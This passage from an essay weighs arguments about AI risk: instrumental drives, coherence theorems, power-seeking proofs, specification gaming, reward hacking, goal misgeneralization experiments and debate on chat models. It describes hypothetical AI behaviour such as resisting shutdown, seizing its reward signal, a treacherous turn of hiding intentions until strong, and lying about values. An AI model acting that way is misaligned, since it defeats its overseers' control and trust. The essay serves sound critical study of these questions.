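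Armstrong and colleagues couldn't run a counterfactual check on Omohundro's philosophical argument, so they considered humans as a possible counterexample. If an AI could have any motivation a human can have, as some writers had argued, then a claim about intelligent agents in general should also hold for humans. But humans don't maximize expected utility. Financial traders probably come closest, and only at work. Many people reject high-powered careers, and some damage their minds for other pleasures. Omohundro had cited the human desire for self-improvement as evidence for his thesis, and Armstrong and colleagues replied that people without this desire should then count as evidence against it.

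Their analysis produced four hidden assumptions behind the strong claim:

1. Either superintelligent AIs would have different motives from a significant part of humanity, or ordinary people would develop the drives if somebody made them superintelligent.
2. An AI gains more from becoming hard to exploit than it loses by becoming an expected utility maximizer.
3. Realistic AIs with utility functions are similar enough for meaningful general claims about almost all of them.
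4. These AIs would have the drives very strongly and would be willing to sacrifice anything else to their goals.

The second assumption is the most interesting because Omohundro had written mainly about the gains from becoming a utility maximizer. A maximizer would give up anything outside its utility function for the smallest increase in expected utility, so an agent that doesn't fully understand its own values could permanently lose some of them by becoming one. The gains may also be small, since people fall for tricks such as extended warranties but don't usually fall for the same obvious trick repeatedly. A group of agents might also agree to be less than fully rational to stay together. The pressure to become a maximizer therefore depends on how much competition there is in an agent's surroundings, not on its intelligence.

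Armstrong and colleagues also argued that the drives should be taken seriously because critics kept proposing easy ways to remove the danger and defenders kept finding flaws in them. This is fair evidence that a machine like Omohundro's robot would be hard to control, but much weaker evidence that future AI will resemble the robot, because critics who propose a fix have usually accepted the description of the machine.

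They also suggested treating Omohundro's account as a simplified model, like economists' supply and demand curves. The model would be useful even if no real AI matched it, because a designer could ask how a particular system would differ from it and whether the difference makes the system safer.

### Goals that somebody has to encode

Armstrong and colleagues defended the third item on the list by contrasting the simple goals that people had proposed for AI with human morality, which would be hard to encode. Their own unnoticed assumption, that machines get their concepts from programmers, therefore also supports the strong claim. Bostrom's view that simple goals are easier to build is likewise most plausible if someone writes down the machine's goals, because a programmer can specify the digits of pi in a few lines but could never finish listing everything that people value.

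Complexity affects a system differently when the system learns from examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because if one component such as boredom were left out, the best possible future might consist of a single pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compared this to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but neural networks trained on photographs of faces almost never do. She guessed that writing out human values from memory seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion without revising it for deep learning.

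Her comparison shows that something complicated is not necessarily hard for a machine to learn. It is less convincing as a reason to expect good behaviour, because a face generator only has to produce output that looks like the examples, while an AI would also have to act on the values it had learned.

The weak claim, that an AI could develop the drives, holds about as well for a trained network as for a programmed robot. The strong claim has less support for a trained network, because it rests partly on the assumption that the AI's goals are simple, and a trained network's goals need not be. Defenders of the strong claim would have to show that training produces goals that are dangerous for some other reason.

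### When every behaviour maximizes something

Armstrong and colleagues also remarked in 2014 that any sequence of decisions maximizes some utility function, though perhaps a very obscure one. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah used this observation to object to the whole line of argument.

His construction works for any agent. It assigns a complete history of the world, *h*, the utility U(*h*) = 1 if the agent does in *h* exactly what it would actually do at each moment, and U(*h*) = 0 otherwise. The agent always achieves the highest possible utility by behaving as it would anyway. A robot that makes meaningless twitches is therefore an expected utility maximizer, and so is a robot that always lets people switch it off.

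The construction also applies to the traveller, whose utility function could give a score of 1 to a history in which it circles between the three cities until its money runs out. In that case it spends three cents a lap on what it values, and nobody has exploited it. The money pump seemed to show a mistake only because readers assumed the traveller cared about where it ended up and how much money it had left.

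AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that coherence is compatible with any behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

The obvious way to restore a connection is to restrict the utility function. If it may depend only on results, such as the agent's final location and bank balance, then neither the twitching robot nor the circling traveller is maximizing anything sensible. But the argument then needs a reason to think that an AI will care about results, which the theorem does not supply. Training might provide one, since an agent earns less reward by going round in circles if a reinforcement learning environment rewards only what it finally achieves. This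 is a respectable reason, but it depends on the training method, so it needs checking again whenever the method changes.

### The search for a theorem

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who worked at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, objected to an earlier step. Writers on AI safety had often said that theorems prove an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argued that no such theorem exists.

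The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem derives a utility function from the four conditions. It contains nothing about dominated strategies, so Thornley asked whether advanced AI will satisfy the conditions.

Completeness illustrates the gap. An agent might have no preference between a holiday in Rome and a holiday in Oslo. It might also prefer Rome with ten dollars to Rome alone, yet have no preference between Rome with ten dollars and Oslo. If it valued the two holidays equally, the extra ten dollars would make it prefer Rome. The agent therefore has no ranking of the two cities, so no single scale of utility can represent its preferences.

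Such an agent can avoid exploitation by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Otherwise, it could swap Rome and ten dollars for Oslo, then swap Oslo for Rome, and end up ten dollars worse off. Under this rule, it refuses the second swap and keeps Oslo, without ever deciding which city it prefers.

Shah's claim that every agent maximizes utility is compatible with Thornley's description of agents that don't, because the two use different outcomes. Shah allows a utility function to score the whole history of an agent's behaviour, so any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Thornley asks about preferences between particular options, such as holidays, and in that sense an agent can fail to maximize utility without losing anything. Anyone who uses the coherence argument has to choose between these readings, and neither proves that capable AI will pursue outcomes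 relentlessly.

One could define a coherence theorem more loosely, as any result that links avoiding a sure loss to having some kind of order in one's preferences. The traveller with circular preferences would then be an example. But a result about circular preferences does not establish completeness, and deriving a utility function requires all four conditions.

### Pseudo-agents

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replied to Shah that coherence arguments still show a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if no theorem guarantees it. An agent that notices an inconsistency in its preferences has some reason to remove it, so an AI that can modify itself may move towards consistently acting to make its favoured outcomes more likely.

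In 2022 Grace pointed out that the pressure need not lead to a maximizer. A creature might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, and corrects this by valuing them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples. Grace thought that repairs like this were probably rarer than successful ones, but she didn't know.

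She introduced the word "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards particular goals without being a utility maximizer. A thermostat is a very simple example, and a better thermostat might also open and close the windows. Far along the same spectrum is a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. All of these systems tend to keep the room at the chosen temperature, but only the last takes every good opportunity to do so.

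Some pseudo-agents may be useful while remaining closer to a thermostat than to a utility maximizer. Grace imagined a household robot that acts only on reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. With enough well-chosen reflexes, it could tidy a house reliably. It would not look for strange new ways to make the house tidier, and it would not tend to turn itself into a maximizer unless a reflex happened to cause that.

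Economic pressure doesn't clearly favour utility maximizers. Customers want to give a machine an objective and have it work out the details, so there is demand for some goal-directedness. But if maximizers do terrible things whenever their goal is slightly wrong, they will also cause smaller problems for their owners, who will pay to avoid them. Grace expected the market to settle on systems that achieve much of what users want without intolerable side effects. She warned that these systems might still have more agency than is good for everyone else, because some of the side effects would fall on other people.

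Grace also described a more reassuring possibility, in which customers mostly want systems such as GPT and DALL-E that turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. She did not predict this, and optimists should not rely on it now that language models also work as agents. The idea of a pseudo-agent still applies, because such a system can carry out a long task for a user without maximizing anything.

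Pseudo-agents are not automatically safe. Exact utility maximization takes too much computation for any physical system, so every real agent, including every human, is a pseudo-agent. Grace considered humans similar enough to maximizers to be alarming.

### Premises true only in a weak sense

These objections suggest a test for arguments whose premise seems true of every possible AI. A reader can find the weakest sense in which the premise is true, then check whether the conclusion still follows if the key word keeps that sense throughout. The test also works on reassuring arguments about AI risk.

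| Premise | Sense that is easy to establish | Sense the conclusion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI maximizes a utility function | Some function fits whatever the AI does | The AI cares about future states of the world and sacrifices other things to them |
| Advanced AI has goals | The AI tends to produce certain results in familiar conditions | The AI finds new ways to produce them and takes every good opportunity |
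| An inconsistent agent is exploitable | Some possible series of trades would drain it | Exploitation is common and costly enough to make the agent change |
| AI could have any goal | Such a mind is logically possible | Developers are likely to build such a mind |
| AI is not a utility maximizer, so it is safe | No machine can calculate every expected utility exactly | The AI does not pursue results persistently enough to do serious harm |

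The test is especially helpful with paradigm-bound premises. Both senses of "maximizes a utility function" apply to a general planner that stores a goal, predicts the results of its actions and picks the action with the highest expected score. A theorist who had this machine in mind in 2008 had little reason to separate the two senses. For a language model, only the weak sense applies automatically. People can keep repeating the premise because it remains true in that sense, without noticing that it no longer supports the conclusion.

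An argument that fails the test is incomplete, but its conclusion may still be true, since somebody may find other evidence for the stronger premise.

### Defining the target by what it can do

Defenders of the older arguments reasonably reply that they never meant to describe everything people call AI. A video game enemy that follows simple rules is called AI, for example, but nobody expects it to take over the world. The arguments are about systems that can bring about difficult results on their own, as humans do, but more effectively. Such a system must be able to notice obstacles and find ways round them, however it works inside. AI companies are trying to build systems with these abilities, and on this view a harmless chatbot shows only that they have not yet succeeded.

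Omohundro stated part of this in 2008, when he called the difference between neural nets and theorem provers irrelevant. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) also dropped the utility function. In its example, a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess while it is off. Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew could understand this and explain it to his friends. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares also defend a version meant to hold for any architecture.

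The one-sentence version avoids Shah's and Thornley's objections because it uses no theorem. But its "should" depends on a hidden premise about the machine's other values and training. Staying on is best for the chess, but the machine will resist shutdown only if nothing else it values, or has learned to do, outweighs the chess. A system trained both to play chess and to accept shutdown might follow Omohundro's reasoning perfectly and still stop when asked.

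"Able to steer events" has a weak and a strong sense too. In the strong sense, it means pursuing one result by every available means. Such a system is dangerous almost by definition, and the dispute is about whether anyone will build it. In the weak sense, it means getting difficult things done, which people and companies already do while accepting limits on their methods. For example, an engineer can build a bridge while refusing to bribe inspectors. Grace similarly observed that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

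A defender can answer that a system that gives up at every obstacle is of little use, and that harder tasks will reward more persistence. This is probably true, but it leaves open how much persistence a given task requires and whether the limits hold as tasks get harder. The defender should also specify in advance which abilities a system must have for the argument to apply to it. Otherwise they could dismiss every well-behaved AI as not yet the kind they meant, and no observation of a real system could count against the argument.

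## Arguments from machine learning and reward, 2016–2022

Omohundro and Bostrom described advanced AI by what it would maximize and left open how to build it. By 2016 deep learning was the dominant paradigm, and researchers were restating the case for concern in terms of training and reward. The new arguments dropped some premises that machine learning had made doubtful but added others, mostly about how reward affects the system being trained.

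### A goal slot in a finished machine

In his 2018 London talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel compared the classic disaster scenario with how people were building AI. He took the scenario mainly from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. In his simplified version, a factory owner finds a superintelligent machine on the doorstep, writes down the goal "maximize paperclip production" and puts it into a slot.

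Garfinkel doubted three features of the scenario:

- A single system suddenly becomes far more capable than every other system and every human.
- The system is already capable when somebody gives it a goal.
- A machine will have great difficulty learning human preferences, because they are too nuanced for anyone to state precisely.

Garfinkel thought it unclear why anyone should expect such a jump. He also said that machine learning roughly reverses the order in which a system gets its capabilities and its goal. Developers first choose a goal or a way of giving feedback, and the system becomes capable as it trains on that feedback. On nuance, he pointed out that researchers had already trained systems to recognize faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can write down exactly how to do either. Grace makes much the same point with the comparison to drawing faces. Garfinkel added that he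 was not a technical researcher and that none of these objections was decisive.

One reader of the talk replied that the classic texts had never put capability first. In those texts, the jump in capability comes from an AI improving itself, so the AI must already be pursuing something. Omohundro's chess robot supports this reading, since it has its goal before it rewrites any of its software. But its goal stays the same while its abilities grow, so goal and ability are still separate in the story. In a trained network, the same adjustments produce both the abilities and whatever goals the network has. Machine learning therefore puts in doubt the premise that goals and abilities are separate, which is present whichever comes first.

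Giving up the separation between goals and abilities doesn't clearly help either side. The same reader pointed out that if a system were capable before it had a goal, people might tell it to do what they mean and let it work out the details, but a mistake would immediately give them a misaligned superintelligence. If goals and abilities develop together, developers can test the system while it is too weak to escape or hide its intentions. They also have to accept whatever goals the training produced.

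The readers also disagreed about nuance. One said that the argument needs only an AI with some values that aren't human values, whether or not it misunderstood anyone. Another asked why, in that case, writers had so heavily emphasized how complicated human values are. The question is fair, because if difficulty of communication was one of the reasons to expect bad values, the argument needs another reason to replace it once it is removed.

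### When the reasons change

Garfinkel called what worried the second reader "justification drift." He said that if a community's interest in AI risk stays constant while its reasons change, its members should treat this as a kind of check engine light, because they may be looking for reasons to support a conclusion they already hold. He admitted that his own reasons had drifted from catastrophic accidents toward the risk that AI would make wars between great powers more likely. He had also met technical researchers who used to worry about a sudden intelligence explosion and now had arguments for catastrophe that didn't need one.

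Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, traced the change in more detail. He described the argument in *Superintelligence* as a combination of the alignment problem, a sudden jump in capability and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. The jump supports three separate steps in that argument:

- One AI system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because no rival system would be close to it.
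- Developers could not solve alignment by trial and error, because they would have no chance to learn from the failures of slightly weaker systems.
- A misaligned system could behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn. With gradual progress, weaker systems would probably try this first and fail.

According to Adamczewski, Grace and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that even if AI progress is gradual, with no sudden jump, human values will eventually lose their influence over the future if people widely deploy misaligned AI systems. Other writers turned to dangers that don't involve misalignment, such as misuse, war and competition that erodes what people value.

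People should change an argument when one of its premises fails, so the change alone is little evidence of rationalization. A critic can tell a repair from a rationalization by checking the steps that relied on the failed premise. Someone who gives up the sudden jump should find new support for each of those steps or become less confident in the conclusion. Grace and Christiano did some of both. Their conclusion is weaker, and they seemed undecided about whether to call the result an existential catastrophe. They also replaced one comparison with another, as a reader of Adamczewski's post noticed. The older argument requires one AI to be far ahead of all other AIs, while the gradual version requires only that AIs be far ahead of humans.

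The repair was incomplete because the gradual version still lacks an explanation of why developers wouldn't correct misalignment while their systems were weak. The same reader suggested that developers might see the problem without knowing how to fix it, and keep using the system because it was aligned enough to be useful. This is a new premise about engineering and business that people can look for evidence about.

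Someone who was rationalizing would keep the conclusion just as strong after one reason for it failed, and rest it on another reason that hadn't. This is hard to detect when nobody has spelled out the new reason. Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a summary of a later interview, reports that Garfinkel found some newer arguments plausible but fragile, and hard to evaluate because nobody had yet set them out at length.

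A community can also seem to drift when none of its members has changed their mind. One commenter on Adamczewski's post pointed out that some people in 2010 must already have thought that bad people using AI was the main risk, and that the community may have since come to include them. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), written after a conference on advanced AI, lists at least six serious arguments that people there held, and says that one can believe any of them without the others. So a critic who suspects drift needs to know what particular people believed and when, and Garfinkel recommended asking them.

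The warning applies equally to people who are not worried. In the discussion after the talk, Garfinkel recalled that the AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That comparison depends on advanced AI being far away. A person who relied on it should worry more as AI gets more capable, or give a new reason not to.

### Specification gaming

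Several of the newer arguments start from reward. Specification gaming means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, as the boat that circled for points did. In another case, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of one face of the red brick. The system learned to turn the red brick to raise that face, without stacking anything.

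The designers wanted the brick stacked and used height as a stand-in because a computer could easily measure it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the first formal definition of this problem, which they called reward hacking. They compare a proxy reward, which the system is trained on, with the true reward. The proxy is unhackable if raising the expected total of proxy reward can never lower the expected total of true reward. Height fails this test because a policy that always turns the brick over, and never stacks it, can collect more proxy reward than a clumsy policy that occasionally stacks it.

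The definition is useful because it does not depend on the system's goals or knowledge. Specification gaming requires only a flawed measure and a process that searches for high scores, so the claim that it occurs is well supported for reinforcement learning in general. An argument for catastrophe also needs a reason to expect systems to resist correction. The brick-turning system did nothing to stop its designers from changing the reward, so theorists had to look elsewhere for that reason.

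### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle whether the instrumental convergence thesis was a real result about intelligent agents or, as sceptics said, came from people imagining machines to be like humans.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world made up of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function *R* assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards discounted at a rate γ between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for more when γ is higher, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

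The authors define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They write V\*(*s*, γ) for the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state *s*, and average over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

They subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent can't control the state it starts in. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit when the agent is very patient.

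For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off permanently or stay on and then choose one of three other permanent outcomes. The reward for each of the four outcomes is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The off state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. The on state has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers, because the agent can pick the best of the three outcomes.

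Now suppose that the agent cares only about the outcome it ends up in. Four different rewards can be assigned to off, A, B and C in 24 ways. Off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so switching off is best in a quarter of cases and staying on is best in the other three quarters. If staying on left 99 outcomes open instead of three, it would be best in 99 per cent of cases.

Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this. If the possibilities that follow one action include a relabelled copy of those that follow another, then under certain conditions at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. They also showed that, for an agent that maximizes average reward over an unlimited future, most reward functions favour avoiding a permanent shutdown state when other lasting outcomes are available. In their Pac-Man example, if we keep the rules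 of movement but change what earns points, most scoring systems still make it best for the player not to die immediately.

A state's POWER is different from the share of reward functions for which going there is best, although both are 3/4 in the small example. The paper gives a case where going to the state with more POWER is usually not the best choice. One route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second route is best for two thirds of the reward functions.

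### What the theorem leaves out

The mathematics is sound, so any dispute has to be about its assumptions and about what people infer from it. Four assumptions matter most:

- The agent follows an optimal policy. Trained networks rarely do, as the authors acknowledge.
- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- Every way of sharing out the rewards counts equally. In effect, the rewards come from a symmetric distribution that treats all outcomes alike.
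- The reward function describes what the agent pursues.

Turner later extended the results to many agents that aren't optimal, including ones that settle for a good enough outcome. The extended results require a decision process that people could redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward. They no longer assume optimality, the assumption that fitted trained networks worst, but they still rely on counting arrangements.

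Counting all rewards equally is a strong assumption, because developers don't pick rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, but added that it may be hard to specify a reward that avoids bad power-seeking. In the small example, a developer who deliberately gives switching off the highest reward has chosen one of the six arrangements that favour it. The other 18 matter only if one of them could easily have arisen instead.

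In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines how far the theorem supports fears of catastrophe. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate. The first is that certain things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The third is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and he raises three objections to using the theorem to support it.

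The theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Thorstad points out that this would explain why an AI already trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would try. The paper only conjectures that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Power in the paper's sense is also compatible with kindness, since an agent that wants to save the whales can seek a better position to save them.

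Thorstad next objects to the counting. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. The same method works on the small example. Suppose we count the switched-off machine as ten different outcomes, one for each of ten shelves it could sit on. There are then thirteen outcomes, and staying on is best in only 3/13 of the cases.

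A defender can accept this result, but it implies that a designer could make the AI safe just by adding Dreamland. The defender can instead say that any sensible agent would value all ten shelves about equally. That is surely right, but it means that some reward functions are much more likely than others, and the counting was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary. The hidden premise is that the list of states divides the world in the way that matters to the agent. This objection doesn't depend on any paradigm, because it applies to the counting, whatever kind of machine the agent is.

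Finally, Thorstad argues that we learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values helping most. By the same arithmetic as before, three quarters of the ways to rearrange his values would make him favour a crime. Yet we wouldn't say he was lucky to turn out harmless, because he didn't get his values through random rearrangement. To know whether an AI could easily have had worse values, we need to know how it was trained, which the theorem doesn't model.

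*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the critique, also objected that the theorems model AI as a "wise fool", clever enough to defeat humanity but simple enough to describe with basic reinforcement learning. This objection is less persuasive because a simple description of an agent's choices can be accurate even if the agent is complicated inside. Economists' simple models of shoppers, for example, are sometimes accurate.

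Thorstad relies on a paradigm of his own when he turns from the theorem to informal arguments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer cures. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused for good moral reasons. He treats the refusal as evidence that such systems would not interpret a badly stated goal so literally. The answer shows that a machine can understand a request better than the old scenarios assumed. But it is evidence about language models pretrained on human text, and only about what the model writes in reply to a question. The same model might behave differently on a long task.

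### Does reward become the goal?

The most contentious assumption was that a reward function describes the agent's goal, and its best-known critic was Turner himself. Turner and colleagues later added a footnote to their paper acknowledging that the assumption is only sometimes roughly true, with the example of chess with a reward for winning.

In 2022 Turner argued that reward is not a trained agent's "optimization target", the thing the agent acts to get. He based this on how the training algorithm works. In policy gradient, a common method, the algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's internal numbers, and the network may never receive the reward as an input. Reward strengthens whatever processes inside the network led to successful actions, and those processes need not involve any thought of reward.

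Suppose developers train a robot to take out the rubbish, and a computer adds to its reward each time it succeeds. The robot may develop tendencies to notice rubbish bags, pick them up and carry them outside. Later it learns that pressing a certain button would also produce reward. It would press the button if it had been pursuing reward all along, but would have no particular reason to if it had learned to pursue an absence of rubbish. Turner therefore called an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

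This contradicted a common argument that an advanced RL agent will take control of its reward signal because RL agents maximize reward. Turner thought the argument confused what an algorithm uses to change an agent with what the agent comes to value. Drexler had made a similar point in 2019. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric, the standard used to judge behaviour when giving feedback, from a target state, which the agent acts to bring about. People acquire many of their target states through feedback, but they don't usually aim at the feedback.

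Some other alignment researchers replied that they already understood the point, which work on learned optimization had made in 2019. Thorstad describes that work as distinguishing external optimization (what training rewards) from internal optimization (what the trained system does to produce its responses). Turner answered that people who accepted the distinction often still reasoned as if they had not.

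A more substantial reply was that training itself may favour agents that seek reward. A network that understands its situation well and chooses whatever it expects to earn reward will score at least as well as one that tries to do the task, and better whenever doing the task is not what earns the most reward. Training selects for high scores, so it should gradually produce the reward-seeker. Turner's supporters answered that training can only strengthen behaviour that the agent actually tries. If the robot never presses the button, nothing reinforces pressing it. The critics replied that this answer holds only if reward matches the task almost perfectly throughout training. Specification gaming gives some reason to doubt that it will.

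Some agents plan by searching, each time they choose, for the actions that will maximize a reward function, so reward is their target. Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target is therefore true of some RL algorithms and false of others.

One of Turner's own arguments depended on the training paradigm. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before the network had a concept of reward. This is plausible for a network that learns to control a robot from scratch. But a language model has already trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that try to maximize it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner later accepted that this made reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, but he still held that people have to show that it happens and cannot infer it from the definition of reinforcement learning. Reports of reward hacking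 in language models do not settle this dispute, because a model can find an unintended way to pass a test without valuing the reward.

If Turner is right, designers can't infer an agent's goal from its reward function. This removes one argument for catastrophe but also a source of reassurance, since a perfect reward function would not guarantee a good goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

An experiment with the video game CoinRun showed how this can happen. An agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin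 and ran to the end.

The reward was correct throughout, so this was not specification gaming. During training, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, and the agents learned the apparently easier one. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. If the agents had crashed into walls instead, the researchers would have called it a capability failure.

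The agents' success rate in reaching the coin is poor evidence that they were looking for it, because the coin is often in their way. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of training. The agent reached the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a simple program that moved or jumped right at random reached it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could come entirely from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it need not mean that the agent had partly learned to seek coins.

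When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents ignored it much less often. This is encouraging for designers who know which two things their training has failed to separate, but less helpful for those who don't. The researchers also found other confusions that are harder to anticipate. They trained one agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since the training never specified whether colour or shape mattered.

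*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that bears on Turner's claim. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner and collected repeated penalties, even though it could see its past rewards and so had the information it needed to stop. An agent that was trying to get reward should have looked for another route, but this one had learned to follow its partner.

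They also found a version without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6, each with exactly two unknowns. In the examples, the computer asked for the value of each unknown before answering. When they asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" So the general problem, that examples can fit several different rules, does not depend on reward and arises for any system that learns from limited examples, including people.

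The word "goal" means very different things in these cases. Shah and colleagues say that a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system performs well at the corresponding task, whether or not it has any desire or inner representation. This weak sense of "goal" is sensible for comparing experiments. But the CoinRun agent never had the chance to plan ahead, hide its intentions or stop someone from moving it, and saying it has a goal in this sense does not show that it would do any of these things.

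Langosco and colleagues also found that the two halves of their CoinRun agent had learned different things. The actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to go right, while the critic, which predicts future reward to guide training, had learned to value a location. Any claim about the agent's goal therefore has to specify which half it refers to.

Thorstad objects that the known examples of misgeneralization involve simple systems and that none comes close to what a catastrophe would require. He argues that a system that has learned from almost every area of human knowledge is much less likely to confuse keys with the chests they open, as one of the agents did. He is probably right about that confusion, but broad training only rules out the confusions it covers, and a system advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will face some situations for the first time. The lack of a catastrophic example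 is also weak evidence, because no system tested so far could have caused a catastrophe.

### Replacing a suggestive word

Turner blamed part of the confusion on the word "reward". People associate it with something pleasant that a creature wants, so it seems obvious that an RL agent will want it. He proposed replacing the word with a description of what reward does, such as "cognition-updater". Readers can test other arguments the same way, by replacing the word the conclusion seems to depend on with a description of the mechanism it refers to, then checking whether the conclusion still follows.

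In the argument about the button, "The agent maximizes reward, so it will seize control of its reward" sounds almost true by definition. If we describe the mechanism, it becomes "An algorithm used a number to adjust this network, so the network will seize control of that number." This conclusion needs another premise, such as that training favours networks that predict the number and act to raise it. That premise may be true, and people can now argue about it directly.

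| Word | Mechanism | What still has to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent learned the *goal* of going right" | Its moves took it right in new levels while it avoided obstacles | It would find new ways to go right if something blocked it |
| "Optimal agents seek *power*" | For most arrangements of the rewards, the best action leaves more outcomes open | Training produces an arrangement like that, and the agent takes options away from people |
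| "The model *understands* that harming people is wrong" | It writes answers about harm that people judge to be correct | The same knowledge controls what it does when it acts |
| "The system is *rewarded* for being helpful" | Behaviour that scored well on a measure of helpfulness became more likely | The system learned to help, and not something else that scored equally well |

The first two rows come from arguments for concern and the last two from arguments for reassurance.

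The description that replaces the ordinary word has to match the system in question. For a planner that searches for the highest reward before each move, "it picks the action with the highest predicted reward" is correct, and the conclusion about the button becomes much stronger. If the correct description differs between kinds of AI, the ordinary word was hiding a paradigm-bound premise in the argument.

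This method can also mislead, because a description of a mechanism can leave out something real. A complete account of the cells in a person's brain might never mention that the person wants a sandwich, even though the person does want one and may go to the kitchen to get it. Similarly, a network that consists only of adjusted numbers could persistently pursue a goal.

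## Chat-tuned language models and the dispute over the older arguments, 2022–2024

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could test how a machine handled a vague instruction in ordinary language. It usually did roughly what the person meant. GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, could also give sensible answers to most everyday moral questions. Neither behaved like the genie in older stories about AI, which grants a wish literally and ruins the wisher.

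Chat models gave both sides of the dispute something to argue about in detail. Some people concluded that the writers who told the older stories about misaligned AI had been wrong about how hard alignment is. The writers replied that their critics had misread them. The Future of Humanity Institute reports that Garfinkel had already doubted that human preferences would be too subtle for machines to learn.

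### Understanding, specifying and caring

The researcher Matthew Barnett made a careful case against the older writers. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguished three achievements that people often run together:

- **Understanding:** the AI knows what people value.
- **Specification:** people have a function they can use, which takes an outcome and reports how good it is.
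- **Caring:** the AI acts to bring about the outcomes that people value.

An AI could understand human values without giving anyone a specification, because it might lie or stay silent when people asked it about them.

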